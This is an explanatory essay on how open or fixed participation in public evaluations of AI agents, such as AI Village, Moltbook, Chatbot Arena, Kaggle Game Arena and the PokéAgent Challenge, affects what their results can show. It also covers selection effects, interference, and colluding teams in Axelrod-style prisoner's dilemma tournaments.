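# Fixed versus open participation in public evaluations of AI agents

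## What is fixed and what is open in a public evaluation of AI agents

A public evaluation of AI agents is a test in which AI systems act over many steps, sometimes for months, while anyone can watch. More familiar AI tests give a system a list of questions and count the right answers. In a public evaluation, the systems play poker, run social media accounts, write software for strangers or share a group chat, and the results appear on a website as they come in. People often call an ongoing evaluation like this an arena, even if it has no winner.

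Some organisers choose a short list of models and run them all under the same conditions. Others let anyone connect their own agent, and a few also let the public talk to the agents, give them tasks or grade their work. The word "open" can therefore refer to several different choices. Whom the organisers allow to take part limits what anyone can conclude from the results.

### One run, from prompt to public record

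The AI Village is a fairly clear example of what is fixed and what is open. A charity has run it every weekday since 1 April 2025. More than 15 agents, each with its own computer and internet access, share a group chat and work towards a goal, usually a new one each week, such as organising an event. Binksmith's *How the AI Village works* describes the loop each agent goes through.

The model is one identifiable version of a trained language model, such as Claude Opus 4.5. It takes in text and images and produces text. The harness is the software around the model that turns this text into action. On each turn, the harness builds a prompt from the organiser's description of the situation and the tools, the agent's own stored notes, and the latest events, which are chat messages, recent clicks and the reasoning that went with them. The model answers in a fixed format that names a tool and what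 to do with it, such as a click at certain coordinates. The Village server performs the click, takes a screenshot and sends it to the model in a new prompt. Every 40 actions, the harness prompts the model to write down whatever it needs to keep, adds this to the stored notes and begins a new session, because a model can only take in a limited amount of text at a time.

An agent consists of a model and a harness, and an outside observer can easily mistake the effects of one for those of the other. Binksmith mentions that an agent occasionally drops its Twitter account from its notes and never tweets again. The agent might have kept tweeting if its harness had a different kind of memory, but a viewer might attribute the silence to the model.

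People fill the remaining roles. The organiser runs the evaluation and sets its rules, while the operator configures and runs an agent. In the Village, one team does both. On Moltbook, a Reddit-style social network for AI agents that launched in late January 2026, the operator is usually whoever installed the agent on their own machine. According to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026), agents register there with an API key (an access code for software), and linking to a human operator is optional. Cohney (2026), in *What the Moltbook experiment is teaching us about AI*, explains that the operator also writes a file describing how the agent should behave. Such files can be very restrictive. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) reproduces a set of rules that tells an agent to avoid controversy, to treat other agents with caution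 and, "When in doubt, do not act." An agent under those rules will probably post little, whichever model it runs on.

The audience is everyone outside the organising team who watches, messages, helps, hinders, funds or rates the agents. The Village's audience gets a live view and a timeline of past goals, and researchers in it also get more than a year of transcripts.

### Four permissions

An organiser who calls an evaluation open may be allowing participants to do any of four things: enter an agent, build the harness, message or help the agents during a run, or supply the tasks or the scores. An evaluation can allow any one of these without allowing the others.

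The table compares five cases: the Village, Moltbook, Agent Arena, Poker Arena and Social Arena. Arena, the organisation behind arena.ai, compiles the Agent Arena leaderboard from the jobs people bring to its Agent Mode, which dates from 4 June 2026 according to Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026). Poker Arena is a Texas Hold'em contest with cash prizes, and dev.fun's *The Sandbox* explains it to prospective entrants. In Social Arena, the San Francisco start-up Arcada Labs runs five agents on the social network X.

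| | Who may enter an agent | Who builds the harness | Who may message or help during a run | Who supplies tasks or scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Village | Organiser | Organiser, nearly identical for all models | Organiser, rarely; viewers too until August 2025 | Organiser sets the goals |
| Moltbook | Anyone with an agent | Each operator | Operators and other agents | No set task; votes on posts |
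| Agent Arena | Organiser | Organiser | The person who brought the task | The public supplies the tasks and much of the score |
| Poker Arena | Anyone who verifies through an X account | Each entrant | The agent's owner, by chat, in some formats | Organiser sets the game and the scoring |
| Social Arena | Organiser | Organiser, one system prompt | No helpers, though X users can react to posts | Organiser sets the task; X users supply the score |

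Three of the five have a fixed set of models, but only the Village now keeps all four permissions in the table largely to itself. Agent Arena doesn't let outsiders enter models, but its users do much of the scoring. Its first leaderboard used five signals, of which three came from users (their approve and disapprove buttons, their praise and complaints, and whether they accepted a correction) and two from logs of the agent's errors. Poker Arena lets outsiders enter almost anything and calculates scores from the hands played. On Moltbook, outsiders hold all four permissions.

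An element listed as closed can still be open to some outside influence. Village agents have email addresses and browse the web, so outsiders can reach them with advice or distractions, though Binksmith says this happens infrequently. At Poker Arena, dev.fun tells owners that they can correct an agent in chat during a competition, for example by writing "stop bluffing rivers". In its sandbox format, by contrast, the entrant submits a bundle of files, which dev.fun runs in an isolated environment.

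"Open" can also describe models and data, but these senses have little to do with participation. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the trained parameters, so that anyone can download and run it. The Village keeps a place in its main chat room for the best open-source model, but outsiders cannot enter that model or any other. Open data means that the organiser publishes what happened, as the Village also does. Published transcripts let outsiders check the organiser's interpretation of a run but not change the run. Conversely, a Poker Arena entrant can use a proprietary model through a paid service without disclosing which one.

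### What it takes to say that a model caused a result

Social Arena is a public evaluation with a very simple design. It began on 15 January 2026 with Claude Opus 4.5, GPT 5.2, Grok 4.1 Fast, GLM 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro, all under the same system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before anything else). The Decoder's *A new benchmark pits five AI models against each other* describes an hourly cycle in which each agent checks current trends, reviews its own performance figures, researches material, and then posts, replies, likes, shares or takes no action. After each cycle, the agent receives new engagement figures so it can adjust.

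In the early figures, Claude Opus 4.5 led with around 86,000 cumulative views and GPT 5.2 had about 83,000, with the rest far behind. Grok 4.1 had the most followers, at 76. The accounts had also drifted to different subjects, with Grok posting about Musk and space travel, Claude about sport, Gemini about technical AI topics, and GPT 5.2 about animal behaviour.

Suppose someone concludes that Claude Opus 4.5 is better at social media than Grok 4.1 Fast. That conclusion could be wrong in two separate ways. It lacks internal validity if something other than the model produced the result, and it lacks external validity if the result does not hold elsewhere, for instance on another platform, in another month or for an account with a real following.

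The shared system prompt improves internal validity by ruling out one alternative explanation for differences between the models' results, but several others remain. Each model has only one account, and one lucky post permanently raises that account's cumulative count. Because the agents adjust to their own figures, early luck can also change what an account posts next. The Decoder reports that the agents run with different "personalities" but does not say whether Arcada Labs wrote these or whether they emerged. If Arcada Labs wrote them, the personality changes whenever the model does, and nobody can separate their effects using the view counts. With one account per model, the gap between 86,000 and 83,000 does not support a ranking.

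External validity looks weak because the numbers describe five obscure accounts. The Decoder notes that no model had gained significant organic traction at that point. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026), which examined 15 days of Moltbook posts, has a different problem. It names the lack of a human comparison as its most important gap in external validity. Without the same analysis of, say, a Reddit forum on machine learning, we can't tell whether the patterns are specific to agents or appear wherever anyone discusses AI news.

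"Produced the result" also needs a definition. The causal effect of a change is the difference between what happened and what would have happened with only that thing changed. If Y(Claude) is the number of views an account gets when Claude runs it, and Y(Grok) is the number the same account would have gotten over the same weeks with Grok, then the effect of using Claude instead of Grok is Y(Claude) − Y(Grok). Only one of these numbers can be observed, because the same account cannot be run twice over the same weeks.

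The usual solution is to assign models at random across many cases and compare averages, so that lucky posts and difficult users are spread roughly evenly across the models. Arena draws a model at random for each session and reports the expected difference in outcome against a baseline, typically an even mix of the models on offer. A positive score therefore means that a model did better than a random pick from that list, and changing the list can change the score. Arena logged about 160,000 tasks in one week, which is enough for averages to be useful, but five X accounts are too few.

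Even with randomisation, the comparison relies on the no-interference assumption, which is that what happens to one agent depends on the conditions assigned to that agent, and not on which other agents are present or what they and other people do. This seems mostly reasonable for Agent Arena, because one person's coding session rarely affects another's.

In poker, an agent's score depends on its opponents, because every chip one player wins is a chip another player loses. *Poker Arena* (Singla, Garg and Singh, 2026), a research platform separate from dev.fun's contest of the same name, had seven models play 50 tournaments of 20 hands at one table. Claude Opus 4.6 finished 15,730 chips up, Kimi K2 finished 12,558 down, and the seven totals add up to zero. If a stronger player had taken Kimi's seat, Claude would very likely have won less, even though Claude itself was the same.

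Organisers can reduce interference between agents. Poker Arena delays its public stream by one hand because, as dev.fun explains, agents could otherwise read other players' chat during a hand and exploit it. It also has a separate track, described in dev.fun's *The benchmark lane*, where every entrant faces the same fixed opponent. In a shared social world, any such fix would stop the world from being shared. The company Emergence AI built four identical simulated worlds, each populated by agents from one model, and a fifth that mixed all four models. According to Shaastra's *How AI agents societies evolve*, the main finding was that one agent's action has a cascading effect on the others. A model's behaviour in the mixed world is therefore partly a response to the other models.

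### Three questions

How much this matters depends on what the organiser wants to know. Three questions are common, and each requires different evidence.

Finding out which model is better requires the strictest controls. The organiser has to keep the harness, the task and the opponents the same and change only the model. Outside help that reaches only some agents damages the comparison. The organiser also needs an agreed score, because different measures can rank the models differently. In Singla and colleagues' tournament, Claude Opus 4.6 won the most chips but came fifth of seven on the average of nine measures of playing skill, such as bet sizing and reading opponents. Grok 4 topped that average and came second on chips.

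When the goal of an evaluation is to find out how well the best agent anyone can build performs, it hardly matters how much of the result is due to the model. Poker Arena accepts a hand-written Python bot, a fine-tuned model, a file of decisions or an agent that runs on a language model, so the winner might not contain a language model at all. Internal validity then depends only on whether the agent followed the rules and had no undeclared help. The result is also only a lower bound, because it reflects the best that these entrants built for this prize while paying for their own model calls, and someone who did not enter might have done better.

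When the question is how a mixed population of agents and people behaves, interference is the object of study, and removing it would leave nothing to observe. The unit of analysis is the whole population, and there is usually only one. Moltbook happened once, with the people who turned up, so it is hard to say what would have gone differently under other rules. Its individual posts are also poor evidence about individual models because, as Cohney points out, nothing stops a person from opening a terminal and posting by hand. Such posts spoil the data for comparing models, but a study of what happens to a network that strangers can join has to count the people who write them as part of the population.

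## The argument for a fixed, known set of models

An organiser who picks the models and runs them all in the same way is relying on an argument with four premises:

1. The aim is to compare named models.
2. Comparing models requires common conditions.
3. Outsiders who enter agents decide for themselves whether to take part and how their agents run.
4. Knowing the exact version of each model makes it possible to repeat a run and interpret its logs.

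If all of this is right, the organiser should choose the models and turn other people's agents away, as the AI Village does. The argument is good when the goal is to find out which model is better. Parts of it fail when the goal is to find the best agent anyone can build, or to study how a mixed population of agents and people behaves.

The argument's first premise is that the evaluation aims to compare named models, which is up to the organiser. A prize contest that accepts hand-written bots has a different aim, as does a study of Moltbook, so the argument fails for both. The other premises are still worth checking, because contests and population studies can run into the same problems.

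### Common conditions

Reiter (2025) gives an example of what goes wrong when models are tested under different conditions. In SWE-bench Verified, models fix real software bugs. OpenAI reported much higher results for its o1 model than Alejandro Cuadron got when he ran the test himself, because OpenAI had changed the set-up. Reiter thinks the change might be justified but made comparison with other systems meaningless. Readers could not tell how much of the score came from the model and how much from the set-up.

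Testing every model under the same conditions can still be unfair, because a prompt or a set of tools can suit one model better than another. Results from a shared harness only show how well each model does in that harness. Arena tested 21 combinations of model and harness for coding and found that the harness can change the cost a lot even when success rates are similar.

This premise is too strict for a contest to find the best agent. Entrants should be free to write their own prompts and build their own tools, because the contest tests that skill. Only the task, the rules and perhaps the budget need to be the same. A study of a mixed population doesn't need a common set-up either, because the differences between agents are part of its subject.

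### The best of twenty entries

Outside entrants choose whether to enter, so the field may be unrepresentative. They may also try several agents and submit only the one that did best, which distorts scores even if everyone follows the rules and all the agents are equally good.

Suppose an organiser scores 20 entries on 100 tasks each, and every entry has a true success rate of 50%. The standard error, or typical size of a chance deviation, is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average about 1.87 standard errors above the mean, so the expected best score is 50 + 1.87 × 5, or about 59%. A single entry has roughly a 3% chance of getting 60 or more tasks right, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does so is about 44%.

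On a fresh set of tasks, the winner's expected score would return to 50%. Longer tests also help. With 1,000 tasks per entry, the standard error falls to 1.6 points and the expected best score to about 53%. With 100 tasks, a rival who enters just one agent, with a true success rate of 55%, will usually finish behind the best of the 20.

This calculation assumes that the entries' scores are independent. Twenty lightly edited copies of one agent would tend to fail at the same tasks, so luck would raise the best score less. The expected best score would be about 57% if the scores had a correlation of 0.5, and about 53% if the correlation were 0.9. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) examines this effect in published rankings. In its scenarios, a developer who privately tests 27 similar variants needs as large a lead to be convincing as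 one who makes between 5 and 19 independent attempts.

Outsiders will struggle to find out how similar the variants are, because the estimate depends on how it is calculated. Yang and Chen trained five versions of one model and gave them two tests. The typical correlation between versions was about 0.9 across all the questions pooled, but only 0.46 for the average of the two test scores, which is the kind of figure used to rank models on a leaderboard. The correlation for the average was lower because the smaller test supplied about 91% of the chance variation in that average. Under a different assumption about how the questions were sampled, it rose to 0.92.

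A fixed set of models doesn't remove the selection effect. If an organiser lists 20 equally good models and scores each on 100 tasks, the expected top score is still about 59%. But the other 19 scores are published too, so readers can see that the winner came from a large field bunched around 50%. With outside entrants, readers may not see the failed attempts. The selection effect is therefore a reason to publish every attempt. This is easier with a fixed set, but an organiser could require it of outsiders too.

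Lack of statistical support is often a bigger weakness in a ranking than hidden selection. Yang and Chen checked 394 cases on the Open LLM Leaderboard in which one developer's model ranked directly above another's. In 391 of them, the lead lacked statistical support even without any allowance for selection.

Self-selection doesn't matter much in a contest for the best agent, because the aim is to pick the best entrant. The winning score is still inflated and needs to be checked with a new test before anyone relies on it. A mixed population forms through self-selection, which limits what researchers can say about other populations but doesn't justify excluding anyone.

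### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of selective publication involves large companies on Chatbot Arena, which began in 2023 and belongs to Arena (formerly LMArena). A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena then uses a statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model to find the skill ratings that best fit the votes. Developers can choose which version of their model to publish, although the set of models looks fixed because the organiser decides which ones appear on the leaderboard.

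Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined data on 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They found that some developers had tested many variants under code names and published only the score of the one they preferred. Between January and March 2025, they counted 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, 10 from Google and none from academic labs. Meta's total rises to 43 if the separate leaderboard for image tasks is included.

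It is less clear how much this raises a score. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in a summary of their findings, but about 50 points from 20 variants in the main text, which is hard to reconcile. Some of the gain would also reflect a better model, because they assume the variants differ in skill as well as luck.

Their live tests are more informative. They submitted two identical copies of a small model, Aya Vision 8B, without telling the organisers that the two were identical. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

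In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objected that the simulated gain depends on a spread that the researchers had picked arbitrarily. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes come in. It added that the confidence intervals of the two identical copies overlap. It also denied favouring large companies, saying that any provider could test as many variants as capacity allowed and that it had helped Cohere, where several of the researchers work, to test nine models that year.

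LMArena seems to be right that the simulated figures depend heavily on an assumption. Its reply about overlapping intervals is weaker, because the overlap suggests that the 17-point gap is probably chance, and a developer who can publish the better of two scores benefits from chance. If those intervals, of about ±21 points, are the usual 95% intervals, the standard error is about 11 points, and the best of 27 equally good, independently scored variants would score on average a little over 20 points too high. LMArena's figure of 11 points for 50 tests implies a standard error of about 5, which is plausible with more votes. So the two sides' evidence is fairly compatible, and the inflation depends mostly on how many votes come in before and after the developer picks a variant.

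New votes gradually correct for a variant's lucky score, but they don't remove the advantage of having been chosen to suit the voters. A developer who tries 27 variants also learns which kind of answer Chatbot Arena's users like. LMArena sees this as a benefit, because a good benchmark should help people find the best model. Singh and colleagues see a risk of overfitting, or getting better at the test without getting better in general. A variant chosen this way is better at pleasing these voters, but people tend to infer more than that from a top leaderboard position.

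Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Cohere's models compete on the leaderboard, and Arena's *FAQ* lists model labs among the customers for its paid evaluations.

Arena has since changed some of its rules. In its reply, it promised that if more than 10 models had been privately tested in parallel, it would mark scores as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had arrived. By September, LMArena (2025) was marking the score of any privately tested model as preliminary until it had "enough" fresh votes, and keeping a public list of retired models. Under Arena's policy of 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the developer of a model that gets a public score before its general release must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. Llama 4 is an example of why this might be necessary, since Meta had entered a version customised for human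 preference, according to an LMArena statement that Willison (2025) reproduces.

Both of these policies also let developers choose a system prompt for their own models, so testing conditions weren't entirely the same across the leaderboard. A later version, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, drops that permission but still lets developers test several variants privately and withdraw them. Singh and colleagues had asked for a ban on withdrawing scores and a published limit on private variants, for example three at a time, but Arena's policy contains neither. Private testing is also routine. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reports more than 300 pre-release tests and more than 400 public models.

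### Repeating a run

If an agent starts behaving differently partway through an evaluation, its logs are much easier to interpret when the organiser knows that the model and harness stayed the same. Someone reading them can then look for the cause in what happened at the time, without having to consider whether an outside operator switched models. Known versions also let someone rerun the whole evaluation to see whether the ranking holds up, which is the most direct way to check whether it was due to luck.

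Knowing a version's name isn't enough to repeat an evaluation, because the developer also has to keep offering that version. Arena requires access for only 30 days after launch. Singh and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena had, without announcing it, almost stopped showing users 205 of 243 public models. The environment has to be repeatable too, as a chess position is. The AI Village's agents use the internet, and nobody can restore it to how it was in April 2025, so one of their weeks can't be rerun under the same conditions.

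The organiser of a contest for the best agent mostly needs to keep the winner's files. It can then rerun the agent without knowing which model it uses, although an agent that calls a paid model still depends on that model's developer. A mixed population like Moltbook's can't be rerun at all, but knowing the model versions would still make its logs easier to interpret.

### Kaggle Game Arena

Kaggle Game Arena is a fairly pure example of the fixed design. Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a data science platform that Google owns, launched it in August 2025 with a chess exhibition between eight models. Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published* lists them as Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3, o4-mini, Claude 4 Opus, Grok 4, DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2. Google's launch announcement, *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, calls them frontier models and gives no rule for choosing them.

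For each game, a common harness connects the models to the board and enforces the rules. Google says that the code for the harnesses and games is public. In the first chess ranking, the models received only text, with no tools and no validation of their moves, so no model could have won because its operator had given it a chess engine. The harness doesn't equalise how much computing a model uses on each move, which depends partly on how its developer built it, but Game Arena's later leaderboard for Werewolf lists the average cost per game next to each rating.

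Without move validation, a single rating combines a model's skill at the game with its ability to propose legal moves, and a model can understand a position well but still keep proposing illegal moves. *A Statistical Framework for Game-Based AI Evaluation* offers a way to separate the two by modelling how often games end early through timeouts or invalid moves, and then who wins the games that finish properly.

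Google announced that every pair of models would play more than a hundred matches. The organisers later gave the figure as "40+ matches per pairing", in a statement quoted by Chessdom. Eight models make 28 pairings, so 40 matches each would make 1,120 games, or 280 per model. If two models are equally good and there are no draws, the standard error of a 40-game result is about 8 percentage points. That is too large to separate closely matched models on their head-to-head games alone, although their results against other opponents help.

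Forty games were enough to separate the top two. Chessdom gives o3 an estimated human rating of 1686 and Grok 4 one of 1395. On the usual Elo scale, a gap of 291 points means that the stronger player should take about 84% of the points, so Grok 4 would be very unlikely to outscore o3 over forty games. The televised knockout was much weaker evidence, because eight players in a knockout play only seven matches. Google kept it out of the rankings for this reason, though o3 came first in both the knockout and the rankings.

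In February 2026, Game Arena added newer models to its chess leaderboard and introduced Werewolf and two-player poker (Kelly, 2026, *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*). In Werewolf, a team of villagers tries to identify the hidden werewolves through conversation, so a model's result depends on its teammates as well as its opponents. Kelly does not say how many games either new ranking is based on.

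The number of hands matters a great deal in poker, because a good player can lose for a long time through bad cards. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) uses a method that removes much of the luck from each result and reaches the same statistical confidence with a tenth as many hands. It also tests every agent against the same strong poker program. Vals AI's *Poker Agent*, another ranking with a fixed set of models, at least reports its size of 17 models and 20,000 hands.

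### What a fixed set costs

The organiser of a fixed set of models decides which ones can win. Google DeepMind helped to create Game Arena, and in February 2026 its own Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places in both chess and Werewolf. These results aren't evidence of cheating, since an OpenAI model won the first chess ranking and outsiders can inspect the harness. But the organisers chose the games, the prompt format and the competitors, and a developer who disagrees with any of these choices can't enter on other terms.

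The list also goes out of date quickly. The Gemini models that led in February 2026 were a generation newer than those in the exhibition six months earlier. If every pair has to play 40 games, adding one model to a field of eight requires another 320 games, which cost money. Dropping old models saves money but weakens comparisons over time. The Bradley–Terry method can rank A above C without a direct match if A beats B and B beats C. Singh and colleagues argue that retiring models can break such links and make the remaining ratings unreliable.

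A fixed set also provides little evidence about models outside it. Statisticians make a related distinction between fixed and random effects. If an inspector compares three particular schools because she wants to know about those three, she is treating the school as a fixed effect. If she visits 30 schools chosen at random to learn about all the schools in the country, the school is a random effect, and she also needs to know how much schools differ.

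Suppose that models' true win rates against some standard opponent have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If an organiser played a million games with each of eight models, it would know those eight win rates almost perfectly. But its estimate of the average win rate for models in general would still have a standard error of 10/√8, or about 3.5 points, and more games with the same eight models wouldn't reduce it. That figure also assumes that the organiser drew the eight at random, but organisers usually pick the best-known models.

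Conclusions about agents in general are even harder to draw, because an agent includes a harness as well as a model. If every model uses the same harness, the results don't show how much scores would change with a different one. Open entry usually brings in more harnesses, although people who volunteer their agents aren't a random sample either. The August 2025 games are good evidence that o3 played better chess than Grok 4 in Kaggle's text-only harness, but poor evidence of how well AI agents play chess in general.

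## What open entry can show that a fixed set cannot

Outsiders who thought they could get better chess out of o3 or Grok 4 had no way to show it in Kaggle Game Arena. The case for open entry is that outsiders may find better ways of using a model than the organiser does, that varied entries may reveal strategies and failures that a short list of models would miss, and that the results depend less on one organiser's choices.

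### Better ways of using a model

The PokéAgent Challenge is a good test of whether outsiders find better methods, because the organisers entered strong agents of their own. It was a competition at NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference. Karten, Grigsby and colleagues (2026) report in *The PokeAgent Challenge* that more than 100 teams took part, including university groups and solo developers. There were two tracks. In the battling track, agents fought each other in a simulator of Pokémon's two-player battles, where each side hides much of its team. In the speedrunning track, an agent started Pokémon Emerald from the beginning and tried to beat the first gym leader, the game's first major boss, as fast as possible. The game kept running while the agent computed its next action, so slow agents lost time.

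No frontier model made real progress in speedrunning without a sophisticated harness. The raw models wandered, repeated failed actions or got stuck in conversations, and completed effectively 0% of the route. Coding harnesses such as Claude Code weren't enough either, because agents running in them lost track of their progress. The organisers' own harness had a route-finding tool, a long-term memory and separate sub-agents for fighting battles, getting unstuck and checking whether a goal was complete. Gemini 3 Flash was the fastest of the five models they ran in it.

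Of the 22 teams with valid speedrunning entries, six finished the route, and at least five of those beat the organisers' best average time.

| Player | Method | Time to beat the first gym |
|---|---|---|
| Best human speedrunner | | 18 min |
| Heatz (1st) | Scripts written by a language model, then trained neural networks | 40 min 13 s |
| Hamburg PokéRunners (2nd) | Reinforcement learning | 1 h 14 min 43 s |
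| Average human | | 1 h 22 min 5 s |
| Anthonys (3rd) | Language model with route-finding | 1 h 29 min 17 s |
| Deepest (5th) | Gemini 2.5 Flash with tools and a guidebook | 2 h 4 min 29 s |
| Organisers' best | Gemini 3 Flash in their harness | about 2 h 24 min (average) |

An organiser relying only on its own harness would have concluded that AI agents take nearly twice as long as an average person, when an agent could finish in half the person's time. Some of the gap may be luck, because teams could submit repeatedly, while the organisers' figure is an average over several runs, but luck is unlikely to explain a difference of more than an hour and a half.

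In a similar case earlier in 2025, an independent developer, Joel Zhang, set up the live stream on which Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue, according to Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025). The first run took 813 hours, during which Zhang kept changing the harness. A second run with the finished harness took 406.5 hours, but it also used a newer version of the model, so the harness may not account for all the time saved.

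Part of what the PokéAgent entrants found was how to use a language model less. Heatz used one to split the route into subgoals and write a script for each, then trained neural networks to imitate the scripts and improved them with reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for progress. Those networks played the winning run. Hamburg PokéRunners relied on reinforcement learning throughout. Anthonys used a language model to play, but a conventional algorithm worked out its routes on a map read from the game's memory. Deepest beat the organisers' average with an older model than theirs, but it gave the model a guidebook that listed where to go and which Pokémon to choose. These methods are legitimate in a contest for the best agent, but they make a fast time weak evidence of what the language model contributed.

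Outsiders don't always beat the organisers. The battling track used two rule sets, and in one of them an agent that the organisers had kept private finished the qualifying round above every entrant. In the other, FoulPlay, a search program by a single developer, beat all the organisers' agents. Teams that had extended the organisers' published agents took 13 of the 16 places in the finals, so the entrants' success owed a lot to the strong agents and millions of recorded battles that the organisers had released.

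Custom harnesses may also matter less as models improve. *SpeedrunBench* (Fujinuma, Kamahori et al., 2026) ran every model in OpenCode, a general coding harness, and Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 all reached the first gym badge in Pokémon Blue. Opus 5 did best, taking about 160,000 frames of game time, roughly four times the human record. This doesn't overturn the PokéAgent result, because Pokémon Blue is a different game and *SpeedrunBench* counted frames, not hours.

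Pokémon Blue is also famous, and models may know much of the route from their training data. In *GameBoyWorlds*, Ashok, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on two fan-made Pokémon games with little documentation. The agent had an elaborate harness with planning and memory, but it failed to obtain its first Pokémon in either game. They mostly tested smaller models, so a stronger one might do better. For now, outsiders seem to have room to improve on an organiser's harness, especially in unfamiliar tasks.

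### Why tit for tat won

Open entry also changes which opponents an agent meets. The classic example is a pair of computer tournaments of the prisoner's dilemma that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. In this game, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 points and the other player gets nothing. In a single round, defecting scores more whatever the other player does. But in the iterated game, the same two players meet repeatedly, so defecting now may lose the other's cooperation later.

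Axelrod recruited the entrants for his first Prisoner's Dilemma tournament mainly from experts in game theory (*Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, 1980), so it was less open than a modern arena. Each entrant submitted a program, and Tesfatsion (*Notes on Axelrod's Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma (IPD) Tournaments*, 2003) counts 14 entries plus a program that chose at random. Every program played 200 rounds against each of the others and against a copy of itself. The winner was tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's last move. The second tournament drew 62 entries, again with a random program added. Tit for tat won again, even though all the entrants knew how the first tournament had gone.

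Tit for tat's win is good evidence for open entry, because Axelrod did not expect the simplest program to win. But tit for tat also needed the right opponents. It can't outscore an opponent in a single game, because it defects only after the opponent has. It wins tournaments by drawing many games at a high score, which requires other programs that cooperate but retaliate when exploited.

Suppose four programs enter under Axelrod's rules: tit for tat, a program that always defects and two that always cooperate. Tit for tat scores 1,999 points, and the defector wins with 2,404, mostly by exploiting the two cooperators. If two more copies of tit for tat replace the cooperators, the original still scores 1,999, but the defector drops to 812 and comes last. Tit for tat's rank improves only because the other entrants changed.

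The same thing happens in larger fields. In *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament* (Rogers, Dash and colleagues, 2007), tit for tat came fourth in a standard test population of 18 programs. When noise reversed about one move in ten, it came sixth, behind a program that always defects. One accidental defection can set two copies of tit for tat retaliating against each other.

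An organiser who wants variety could collect a varied field once and then close entry. In *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017) used a collection of more than 170 opponents, far more than either of Axelrod's tournaments had. Such a library provides much of the benefit of open entry and lets others repeat the results. But developers can train against it. Harper and colleagues did, and all their trained strategies won standard tournaments. New entrants make this harder because they bring behaviour that nobody has trained against.

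### The Southampton team

New entrants can also bring their own supporters. In 2004, the organisers of a twentieth-anniversary rerun added noise to the game and invited researchers to enter more than one program each. A team from the University of Southampton entered many. A news report, *New Tack Wins Prisoner's Dilemma*, puts the field at 223 entries, with 60 from Southampton. The team's paper says it entered four groups of 28 programs, or 112. These figures are hard to reconcile, but either would be more than a quarter of the field.

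As Rogers and colleagues explain, the programs couldn't communicate outside the game, so each identified itself to teammates by opening with a fixed sequence of cooperation and defection. The sequence was based on an error-correcting code, so teammates could usually recognise each other despite the noise. Each group had one leader. When an ordinary member recognised its leader, it cooperated for the rest of the game while the leader defected, which earned the leader up to 5 points a round. Ordinary members cooperated with each other and defected against everyone else. Bertram (2004) points out in *Iterated PD* that this also lowered the scores of cooperative rivals.

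One of the leaders won, scoring 13% more than the best competing program. Against unfamiliar programs, it played little more than tit for tat.

In the team's simulations with four helpers and 18 rival programs, the leader averaged 2.57 points a round. An ordinary tit for tat among the rivals averaged 2.10. The best rival, a more elaborate version of tit for tat called Gradual, averaged 2.22, compared with 2.41 when the Southampton programs were absent. The helpers therefore changed both the leader's score and the scores it had to beat. Without them, the leader would probably have finished in the middle, though a reader who saw only the final ranking would conclude that it was the best strategy in the field.

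None of this broke the rules. The University of Southampton's *Prisoner's Dilemma Competition won by ECS team* openly describes the winning solution as one that lets agents collude. Slany and Kienreich also entered a team of cooperating programs, along with a stronger version of tit for tat, which they say ranked first or second as an "individual strategy" in the leagues it entered. They needed the word "individual" because the overall ranking mixed single programs with teams.

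For a second competition in 2005, the organisers limited each institution to 20 programs. More researchers entered teams, and representatives of three different teams took three of the top four places in the tournament without noise. Southampton again won the noisy tournament, by 5%. The limit was unlikely to help much, because in Southampton's simulations a team of one leader and two helpers won 86% of noisy tournaments against 18 rivals. Eliminating the lowest scorers after each round is moderately effective without noise, but it mostly failed with noise because the helpers also scored well.

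An organiser who wants to rank individual agents has to limit each operator to one entry, which only works if the organiser can tell operators apart. The PokéAgent organisers let teams create as many accounts as they liked during practice but only one each in the qualifying round.

Supporters of open entry would be only partly right to count the Southampton win as a discovery that a fixed set would have missed, since two researchers, Delahaye and Mathieu, had already tested "master" and "slave" programs in their own experiments. The open competition added evidence about what people do when they are allowed to enter several programs. Some entrants had their programs help each other, and within a year many more were doing it.

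### What Ante claims and what it has shown

The remaining argument is that open entry makes results less dependent on one organiser. Ante is a recent example. Outside developers connect their agents to this arena through a public interface, and the agents compete for rewards in a repeated task that involves guessing from hints. Ante's operators describe it in *Beyond Static Benchmarks* (14 July 2026).

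By its operators' own count, Ante has more than 71,000 registered agents, 351 million decisions and 128,000 completed episodes, with about 11,000 new episodes a day. At that rate, 128,000 episodes would take less than 12 days, so Ante was either very new or had recently grown a lot. Either way, these totals are little evidence of how agents behave over long periods, which the operators most want to study. The operators also warn that one person may run many agents and that many agents may use the same model, so 71,000 registrations could represent far fewer independent systems.

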